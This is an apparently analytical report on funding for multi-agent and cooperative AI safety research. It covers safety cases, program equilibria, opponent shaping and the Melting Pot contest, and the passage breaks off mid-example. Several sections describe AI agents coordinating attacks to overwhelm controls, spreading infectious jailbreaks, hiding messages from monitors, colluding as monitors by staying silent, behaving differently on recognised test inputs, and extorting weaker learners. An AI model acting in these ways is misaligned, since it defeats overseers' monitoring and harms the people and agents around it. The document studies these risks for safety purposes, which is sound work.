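# Funding for Multi-Agent and Cooperative AI Safety Research: What It Produced and What a Safety Case Can Use

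## What multi-agent safety research studies and what a safety case requires

Multi-agent safety research studies what can go wrong when two or more AI agents act in a shared environment and affect each other's results. Most recent work concerns agents that run on large language models. In these programs, a model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the result and repeats. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a small charity, has funded research on the subject since 2021, and several larger funders have since joined it. CAIF has a $15 million commitment from the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures and supports work on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, meaning the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines and organisations. It spent about £1.7 million in 2024, according to *Cooperative Ai Foundation* on the charity directory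 OpenCharities.

A company that wants to deploy AI agents may have to show that doing so is safe. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that supports each of its claims with evidence. Whether research on groups of agents can supply some of that evidence depends on what the research measures and what the argument needs.

### Agents and their principals

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can influence each other's actions or knowledge. They may do this through messages, calls from one program to another, or edits to a shared document. Two running copies of the same model count as two agents because each has its own context.

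Every agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. In the simplest arrangement, one company is the principal of all the agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes, as is usually true, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Because the company controls both agents, it can fix the fault alone by replacing the free text with a form and having the booking agent stop if a field is empty.

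A company loses that power when the agents work for different principals. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's sales agent. The retailer cannot read the supplier's logs, inspect its agent or switch it off. Both parties want a deal, but each wants the better price. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, though people still handle the supplier's side.

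Deployments of this second kind are still uncommon. The call for proposals for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes most current cases as teams of agents under a single principal. Reid and colleagues heard from industry in mid-2026 that firms seldom connect their agents on purpose, even internally, except in coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task. Researchers who study agents with many principals therefore mostly have to simulate such deployments, which limits what a safety case can take from their results.

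Multi-agent safety research studies failures such as agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents whose differing goals lead to conflict, and agents that cooperate when nobody wants them to. Tests of single agents can miss all of these because the trouble may appear only after many rounds of interaction. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group but explain why this is hard. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers must repeat each run many times. The agents also adapt to each other during the test. Existing benchmarks are simplified to deal with these difficulties, which leaves a wide gap between what testers examine beforehand and what happens in deployment.

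### What a safety case is

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes one as a report arguing that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives nearly the same definition but refers to a training or deployment context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one more exactly, as a developer's argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe means devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Developers have since begun to publish arguments of this general kind for their own models.

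Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Define the macrosystem and the deployment decision. The macrosystem is everything the developer deploys together: the models, the other software and the people who review flagged outputs. The decision might be to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague to examine, so the developer replaces it with concrete statements, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will stay on the company's servers.
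3. Justify assumptions about the deployment setting that do not depend on how the AI systems behave, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from the AI.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse. A subsystem might be one agent together with a program that monitors its outputs.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
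6. Assess the risk that interactions between subsystems cause one.

For the steps that concern AI behaviour, the developer can draw on four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: monitoring, isolation and other measures stop them from causing one.
- Trustworthiness: they could cause one, but they reliably behave as their developers intend.
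- Deference: credible AI advisors judge the systems to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more powerful.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the International AI Safety Report takes its definition of a safety case from Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework and from Buhl and colleagues, and that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the 2024 framework. They also think it departs from established practice in an important way. In aerospace, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. Engineering decisions along the way make an aircraft safe to fly, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy and give less attention to what came before it. If Feakins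 and colleagues are right, a safety case should also include evidence about how a developer trained its agents, and a wider range of research could count. The 2024 framework remains the useful one for multi-agent questions because it gives interactions their own step.

### The evidence for the last step

The fifth step shows what a workable method looks like. A naive estimate would give each of *n* subsystems the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million subsystems and a threshold of 0.1%, *p* could be no higher than about one in a billion, which nobody could establish by testing. Clymer and colleagues reject this model because developers react to what they see. Suppose a developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one clear attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer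 catches any. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that, once attempts begin, is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

A red team, a group that plays the attacker, can estimate both terms by running attempts in a mock environment and counting the outcomes. If one of 1,000 attempts succeeds and the developer catches 900, the result is just over 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues add that an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn about the controls, so the red team should allow it some practice attempts first.

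This calculation relies on the developer having time to respond between attempts. If many systems acted at once, the developer would not have that time, which is one of the dangers the sixth step has to cover.

Here Clymer and colleagues propose three tasks for the developer. The first is to list strategies that are easier for a group than for a single subsystem. Their examples are simultaneous attacks that overwhelm the controls, a "strike" by AI systems that hospitals or power grids depend on, and the pooling of abilities, as when many agents design a weapon that none could design alone. The second is to estimate whether the group could carry out these strategies. The developer could monitor communication and estimate the chance that many illicit messages get through, or measure how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of agents rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The third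 is to predict whether the group would behave this way, by ruling out causes of widespread misbehaviour, such as agents that all pretend to share their developers' aims, harmful ideas that spread through a population, and "infectious jailbreaks", inputs that make an agent misbehave and pass the same input on.

This plan for gathering evidence contains very little evidence itself. The discussion of interacting subsystems includes no original experiments, measured rates or bounds on probabilities. It cites one piece of empirical work on interacting AI systems, a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues in which a jailbreak spreads from agent to agent. That paper documents an attack, which gives a developer reason to worry about the sixth step but doesn't show how to complete it. Clymer and colleagues rate each of their main safety arguments for practicality and strength, but they don't rate the methods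 for groups. They concede that their arguments are much easier to apply to single subsystems, because it would be very difficult, for example, to train a thousand AI systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock company to test the controls.

Their answer to infectious jailbreaks leaves much unresolved. A developer could claim that users cannot refine such jailbreaks by trial and error, that its systems do not share the same weaknesses, that monitoring and restrictions on communication stop the spread, or that it can quarantine affected agents in time. Each claim needs support, and the one about shared weaknesses looks doubtful for a fleet of agents running on one model. Even separate models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both answer wrongly, they give the same wrong answer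 about 60% of the time. Giving the same wrong answers is not the same as being vulnerable to the same attacks, but the finding is a good reason not to assume by default that different models have independent weaknesses.

The macrosystem is also limited in scope, because it contains only what the developer deploys. In the bargaining example, the supplier's agent is not part of the retailer's macrosystem, so the sixth step does not cover it. The agent belongs to the deployment setting, but the third step deals only with assumptions that do not depend on AI behaviour. To make any firm claim about the supplier's agent, the retailer would need evidence from the supplier or from whoever built the underlying model. Such evidence is scarce even for AI products that a company buys itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and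 colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional robot maker that buys a coding agent, and observes that frontier AI developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component.

### When a research result can serve as a premise

A premise is a claim that a safety case relies on and must support with evidence. Clymer and colleagues' definition implies four conditions that a research result has to meet, although they give no checklist for premises.

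1. It states a claim about the deployed system or its setting. A theorem about ideally rational players says something about a company's agents only once somebody has shown that those agents fit the theorem's assumptions.
2. It rests on evidence from matching conditions. Clymer and colleagues use the term distribution shift for a difference between the environment of the tests and that of the deployment. For a group of agents, the things that have to match include how many there are, how they communicate and whose agents they meet.
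3. It gives a bound or a measured rate. The safety case has to bring a probability below a threshold, and a finding that collusion "fell" under some safeguard does not show by how much the risk fell.
4. It holds for the whole deployment period. Users discover new jailbreaks and agents learn from experience. In a multi-principal setting, another company may replace its model overnight.

A passing result might be that, in the company's own production system with up to 50 agents and the current model versions, the monitor misses at most one in a thousand attempts to coordinate an attack, and that this will remain true for the next six months. The six-month claim would need its own support, such as a commitment to repeat the tests after every change.

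The demand for numbers is the most contestable of the four. Buhl and colleagues define "safe enough" in a way that leaves room for qualitative judgement, and people who have tried to put figures on safety cases found it hard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of a case about cyberattacks with seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. They expect the difficulty to grow with the size of the argument, though several independent lines of support for one claim could ease it. Still, without some rate or bound, an evaluator cannot tell whether the risk from interactions between agents is a hundredth of the acceptable total or several times that total.

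### Defeaters

Much research on groups of agents has a different use, which is to identify defeaters. A defeater is a finding or condition that undermines part of a safety case. It may show that a premise is false or an inference invalid, or it may only give a reason to doubt them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety case which claims that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

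*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt it. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches agents that coordinate an attack. An experiment in which the deployed agents coordinate undetected would rebut the claim. If an experiment instead showed similar agents hiding messages in ordinary text, it would undercut the claim, because the deployed agents might be coordinating even when the monitor finds nothing.

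Defeaters are much easier to produce than premises. One convincing demonstration can be enough, without an estimate of how often the failure occurs or a guarantee about the coming months. Clymer and colleagues note the same imbalance in tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer can prove that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that the model lacks it means ruling out everything the testers failed to try. A defeater does need a stated scope. Gohar and colleagues want each one to specify the conditions and the component it applies to, since nobody can test or answer an objection that has no stated limits. For example, an attack on five simulated traders may not undermine a safety case about hospital scheduling.

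Finding defeaters is still valuable, because the developer can then change the system or narrow the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that outsiders search for the flaws, since the people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. But if research produced only defeaters, developers would learn where their arguments fail and still have nothing to put in the sixth step, which Clymer and colleagues left empty.

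### Which results count as funded

Judging what the funding has produced also requires deciding which results to attribute to it. A result counts as funded output only if the funder lists it under a grant or the paper acknowledges the grant. A shared topic is not enough, nor is an author who once held a grant, because researchers usually have several projects and funding sources. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar distinction in its list of grants. Its entry for a 2023 grant to Akbir Khan at University College London describes the funded project and then mentions further work as "related but independent".

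The rule probably undercounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists "selected outputs" for many of its grants and warns that recent grants and outputs may be missing. Four grants from 2025 were not yet on the list when CAIF updated it in July of that year. Papers can also appear years after a grant, and some authors forget to acknowledge their funders.

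## 2020 to 2022: the argument for a separate field and the first grants

Three research agendas from 2020 argued that interactions between AI systems needed their own research field. Each started from a different concern and listed open problems for others to take up. None reported experiments on AI agents. A foundation with money to fund this work followed in May 2021.

### The founding agendas

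Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that AI researchers paid too much attention to games of pure conflict. The best-known successes in multi-agent learning came in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have nothing to cooperate on. Dafoe and colleagues think such situations are rare in real life. In their citation count, about 10% to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, against 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. These figures show only a tilt toward pure conflict, because the papers were classified by keyword and even 15% is a small share.

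They proposed "cooperative AI" as the name for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and named four capabilities it should study. Self-driving cars supply their examples:

- Understanding: a car should realise that a pedestrian who is looking at a phone may not have seen it.
- Communication: a car that spots debris on the road should be able to warn the cars behind it.
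- Commitment: a driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car commits to moving on.
- Institutions: a city can set congestion charges that leave drivers as a whole better off.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI from AI alignment, which tries to give an agent the same goals as its principal. They call alignment a "vertical" problem because one party has priority over the other. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems, where the preferences of several principals all count. Two agents can serve their principals perfectly and still end up in a damaging conflict.

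In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) started from the risk of human extinction and were led to multi-agent problems. They described the use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems. They observed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with single/single delegation, in which one person or one united institution gives a task to one system. They doubted that this arrangement would last, because once one group can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree about its use or sell copies, and rivals will try to reproduce it. The result is multi/multi delegation, with many stakeholders and many systems.

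Critch and Krueger left open whether society could handle this without preparation. As a reason for optimism, they cited the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed 14 years after the discovery that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. As a reason for concern, they cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices collapsed. They recommended technical preparation as a precaution and called this a value judgement, not a prediction. In one of their scenarios, Group A deploys a system that lacks some key ability, Group B releases an open-source algorithm, and A's system finds the algorithm and acquires the ability. This exposes a gap in safety cases, because each group could have written a sound one for what it released.

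Jesse Clifton wrote the third agenda, on conflict between advanced AI systems, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The center considers threats by powerful AI agents a possible major source of such suffering. Clifton asks why capable agents would fight, since fighting destroys value they could have shared. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. On average, war leaves them with *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. They then average *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each is better off by *c*.

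This settlement can fail because each country has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, so they may not agree on *p*. It can also fail if the loser of the simulated war attacks anyway. Clifton therefore emphasized credible commitment, and suggested that AI agents might achieve it by inspecting each other's inner workings. The Center on Long-Term Risk later added that more cooperative AI would benefit anyone who cares about the long-run future, and cited the other two agendas as evidence that people with different motives had reached similar conclusions.

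### The foundation and its first two grants

Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to a wider audience in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. They called for more research on cooperative games, on norms and on tools that promote cooperation, according to a University of Waterloo summary. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe and Clifton are both CAIF trustees, and Clifton is also a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF says it prioritises improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support, a horizon that favours basic theory over tools for current deployments.

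The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first major grant to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. According to CAIF's *Announcements*, the grant was $500,000 and the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million, so CAIF supplied about a seventh of the announced money. In a 2023 talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described the lab's subject as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". He is especially interested in how AI systems, because they can differ so much from people, might avoid such tragedies.

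The second grant helped start Jakob Foerster's lab at the University of Oxford, the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) first announced $200,000, and its grant list records £166,370 for 2021 to 2023. The money paid for the lab's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. FLAIR works on agents that take account of how others learn and may try to influence that learning. Conitzer and Foerster are now also CAIF advisors.

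Acknowledgements link some of the later papers to this money. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Conitzer and his colleague Caspar Oesterheld thank CAIF, Polaris Ventures and a fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also acknowledge CAIF in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Both papers therefore count as funded output, though CAIF was not their only funder. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), an early FLAIR paper, has a looser connection to the money. Schroeder de Witt is one of its four authors, which is not enough to count it as funded output, but the paper shows what the funded lab worked on.

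### Program equilibrium

FOCAL's papers extend an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player in a game submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses the name "open-source game theory" for the wider study of such programs, including those that are not in equilibrium.

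The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first player's result given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Without access to code, each player does better by defecting, getting 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

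Now suppose both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies match, so both cooperate and each player gets −1. A player who submits anything else triggers defection and gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is now an equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, two versions of CliqueBot with slightly different code would defect against each other.

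A second kind of program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches all proofs up to a length *k*, cooperates if it finds such a proof, and otherwise defects. It never cooperates with a defector, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

The hard case is DupocBot against a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent circularity. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be "both copies cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so it can also prove P. Critch, Dennis and Russell show that the argument still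 works with a limit on proof length, provided that *k* is large.

The default action matters a great deal. CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when it meets DupocBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked their proof with the software Lean. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 0 and CupodBot gets −3, the worst result in the table.

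Cooper and colleagues note that proofs about large neural networks may be impossible in practice, and prefer programs that run each other. The simplest is the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε it cooperates at once, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. Suppose ε is 5%. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but every step has a 5% chance of ending the chain with cooperation, so the chain eventually ends. Every program in it copies that result, and both players get −1. A player who always defects instead gets 0 in 5% of cases and −2 in the rest, an average of −1.9. With these payoffs, cooperating gives the higher average payoff as long as ε is below one half.

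These programs do not have to match exactly. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent does, also form a cooperative equilibrium. Agents designed separately by two companies could therefore still cooperate.

The 2024 FOCAL paper deals with larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of those would simulate two more, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary earlier rounds each program has to simulate. A simulated program receives the sequence with its first entries removed, so it has fewer rounds to simulate and the process stops. The programs then behave as if they had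 played a repeated game and could respond to its history. They can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation cannot always achieve this without shared random numbers.

A theorem of this kind shows that cooperation is possible, but a safety case would need more. It is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect, even when each can read the other's code. A developer claiming that its agents will cooperate would therefore have to show which equilibrium they will reach.

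The results also require each agent to read the program that the other will actually run, and a company has good reasons to keep its model's weights secret. The 2022 paper on similarity loosens this requirement by giving a program only one number, which measures how much the other program resembles it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such loosening stops helping if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. The possible outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to safety testing, where a tester sees how an agent behaves on test inputs, and an agent that can recognise those inputs is free to behave differently elsewhere.

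Cooper and colleagues suggest that the theory could be applied to language models, because a prompt is a kind of program that another agent can read. However, a readable prompt does not guarantee what the model will do. The CoopEval benchmark has since studied cooperation among language-model agents, and the Alignment Project, a much larger funding programme, has included questions on open-source game theory. Theoretical work on groups of AI agents still occupies only about ten full-time-equivalent researchers, according to an estimate in Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*.

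### Opponent shaping

Agents that play the prisoner's dilemma many times can also reach cooperation without reading any code, because each can react to what the other did before. Simple learning algorithms usually miss this opportunity. A "naive learner" treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its own policy in whatever direction raises its own reward. For agent 2, with policy parameters θ₂ and expected reward V₂, the adjustment is

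Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is the size of the learning step and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. Two naive learners typically end up defecting all the time.

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), four years before CAIF existed. Their method, LOLA, makes agent 1 maximise the reward it will get after agent 2's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, agent 1 can influence what its opponent learns. To a first approximation, its own update is

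θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂],

where α is agent 1's step size. The first term in the brackets is ordinary learning. The second multiplies what agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by agent 1's influence over that change.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds, and agent 1 returns a fraction *r* of that cooperation. In the table above, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives the other 2 points. The average rewards are therefore

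V₁ = −2 + (2 − *r*)*q* and V₂ = −2 + (2*r* − 1)*q*.

Agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if *r* is above one half. Ordinary learning pushes *r* down with strength *q*, because returning cooperation lowers agent 1's own payoff. LOLA adds an upward push of 2η(2 − *r*). With *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.6 and η = 0.1, the net push is −0.10 + 0.28 = 0.18, so agent 1 returns more cooperation and agent 2 learns to offer more.

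In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts. But LOLA looks only one step ahead, and in the example, with *r* still at 0.6, the total turns negative once *q* rises above 0.28, so agent 1 begins to return less. LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them, and it assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same expectation.

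Lu and colleagues designed model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) to remove these limits. M-FOS treats many series of rounds as one larger game. Each move in the larger game is the choice of a policy for the next series, after which the opponent learns from the result. The reward is the total over all the series, of which there are 100 in the simple games. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then find long-term ways to influence the opponent without a formula for how the opponent learns.

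M-FOS learned to extort naive learners. In the simplified example, an extortionist would hold *r* at 0.6. Agent 2 then does best by always cooperating, which raises its average from −2, the mutual defection score, to −1.8. Agent 1's average rises from −2 to −0.6, so it takes 1.4 of the 1.6 points gained. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first method to learn the known mathematical strategy for extortion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates consistently, then switches between extortion and plain defection. M-FOS also exploited LOLA agents.

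Two M-FOS agents trained together learned to reciprocate and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents. That result depends on the training schedule. Each agent first trains against naive learners, which the researchers gradually replace with another M-FOS agent, because training the two together from the start is unstable and sensitive to initial conditions. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that shapers commonly exploit naive learners, and that two shapers reciprocate.

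Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in the Coin Game, a slightly richer environment in which two players collect coins on a three-by-three grid. Any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. Although M-FOS had access only to past play, not the opponent's policy, it still shaped naive learners and found mutually beneficial play with a copy of itself. In 2023 CAIF gave Akbir Khan £10,000 to develop the approach. His project tested existing methods against new learners and in new environments, and extended them to more complex games.

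All these methods need an opponent that keeps learning from the interaction, and enough rounds for the influence to build up. A language-model agent whose weights stay fixed after release takes no gradient steps during a negotiation, though it may adapt through its memory or the text of the conversation. LOLA and M-FOS were built for a different kind of learner, so a safety case for fixed-weight agents could not rely on their results without new tests.

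### The objection that cooperative skill is dangerous

A general objection to this research is that skills that help agents cooperate can also help them collude against outsiders or coerce each other. M-FOS is a good example, because it reciprocates with its equals but extorts simpler learners.

Dafoe and colleagues themselves raised the objection that cooperation, and the skills it requires, can cause harm. Firms that cooperate on prices harm their customers, and some economists and lawyers fear that pricing algorithms could do this without any explicit agreement. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Cooperation often depends on coercion, for instance when a group punishes cheats, so researchers may be unable to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce.

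In reply, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance, because they help the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. They also argue that larger cooperative groups have historically tended to do better than small parasitic ones. They ask for research to test the hypothesis and suggest looking for skills that favour cooperation, such as making contracts that bind all parties, which may be harder to abuse than making one-sided commitments.

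The cancelling-out argument depends on the gains being widely shared. When M-FOS plays against a naive learner, they are not, and the stronger agent takes most of the benefit. Companies that deploy agents of very different quality could produce the same imbalance.

CAIF's answer is a funding policy it calls differential progress. CAIF wants to support research that advances cooperative skills more than it advances skills useful for deception, manipulation or threats. The policy is sensible but hard to apply, because a funder has to judge in advance which skills a project will advance, and work on opponent shaping advances both kinds.

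Collusion is the more direct problem for safety cases, since developers may use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues model two agents that could each report the other's misconduct. If each is tempted to report, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. In their experiments with small programs, agents could sustain more cooperation when they had more information about each other. A developer who relies on such monitoring therefore has a reason to restrict what the agents can learn about each other, even though the same information could help a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent reach an honest deal.

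## 2023 and 2024: games, contests and the move to language models

The first two grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had helped set up labs. From 2023, CAIF also invited researchers to apply for funding and paid for separate projects at other universities. Its grant list shows ten grants that started in 2023 or 2024. Eight were in dollars and totaled about $2.2 million. The other two were €172,000 for work on collective cooperation and £10,000 for opponent shaping.

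The aims of CAIF's first contest included building consensus on how to measure cooperation and involving more researchers, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page. These aims suggest why CAIF looked beyond the two labs, which mostly worked on theory and on learning algorithms for very small games. Without an agreed measure, nobody could tell whether such methods produced agents that cooperate well with strangers.

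In 2023 most agents in this research were small neural networks that researchers trained from scratch for one game. By the end of 2024 much of the new work used language models, which can play a game from a written description and negotiate in ordinary English.

### The Melting Pot contest

CAIF gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. The contest received 672 submissions from 117 teams. It used Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for multi-agent reinforcement learning that tests agents with partners they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents trained together can adapt so closely to each other's habits that they seem to improve while becoming useless with anyone else.

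*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes four games with 7 to 16 players. In one, Clean Up, players divide their time between cleaning, which helps everybody, and collecting rewards for themselves. Each team submitted a population of agents for every game, and the organisers mixed these with their own "background" agents. In some scenarios the team's agents were the majority and had to keep cooperating when background agents joined them, while in others they were the minority and had to adapt to how the background agents behaved.

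A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, on a scale where 1 matched the best existing method. The organisers published 22 scenarios for practice and kept 51 hidden. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored above 1 on the hidden scenarios.

Much of that apparent progress was not progress in cooperation. The winning entry used no machine learning. It followed separate hand-written rules for each game, including a way to tell team-mates from strangers. The strangers often did badly when they played with high-scoring teams. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory peacefully, and the scoring rule rewarded them for it.

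Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries using labels for the social skills each scenario demanded. They estimated each entry's base rate of success and its ability at each of seven skills. To predict an entry's score in a scenario, they multiplied seven numbers, one per skill, using the entry's ability if the scenario demands that skill and its base rate if it doesn't. For example, an entry with a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 at reciprocity has a predicted score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that demands none of the skills, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37, in one that demands only reciprocity.

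The top entries had the highest base rates, so they did best where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. These estimates fit what the recordings show, but they are rough, because some skills were needed in only a few scenarios and Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands associated with lower scores.

Trivedi and colleagues said they had not expected hand-written programs to exploit the difference between team-mates and strangers. They concluded that ranking teams game by game would have stopped entrants from winning by doing well in only a few games. They also recommended measuring social welfare in several ways, including by the effect on the background agents.

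### Choosing a policy for several people

Any measure of social welfare has to combine the interests of different players. Trivedi and colleagues used the sum of everyone's rewards, for simplicity, and mentioned Nash welfare as an alternative. An AI system with several principals also needs a way to combine their interests, and CAIF gave Ariel Procaccia at Harvard University $233,264 to study this problem. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) has the same title, lead researcher and voting method as the grant, so it is very probably the grant's output.

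Suppose three flatmates share a robot that can cook or clean. Two care only about cooking and one only about cleaning. If the robot cooks for a fraction *p* of the time, the first two each get a reward of *p* and the third gets 1 − *p*.

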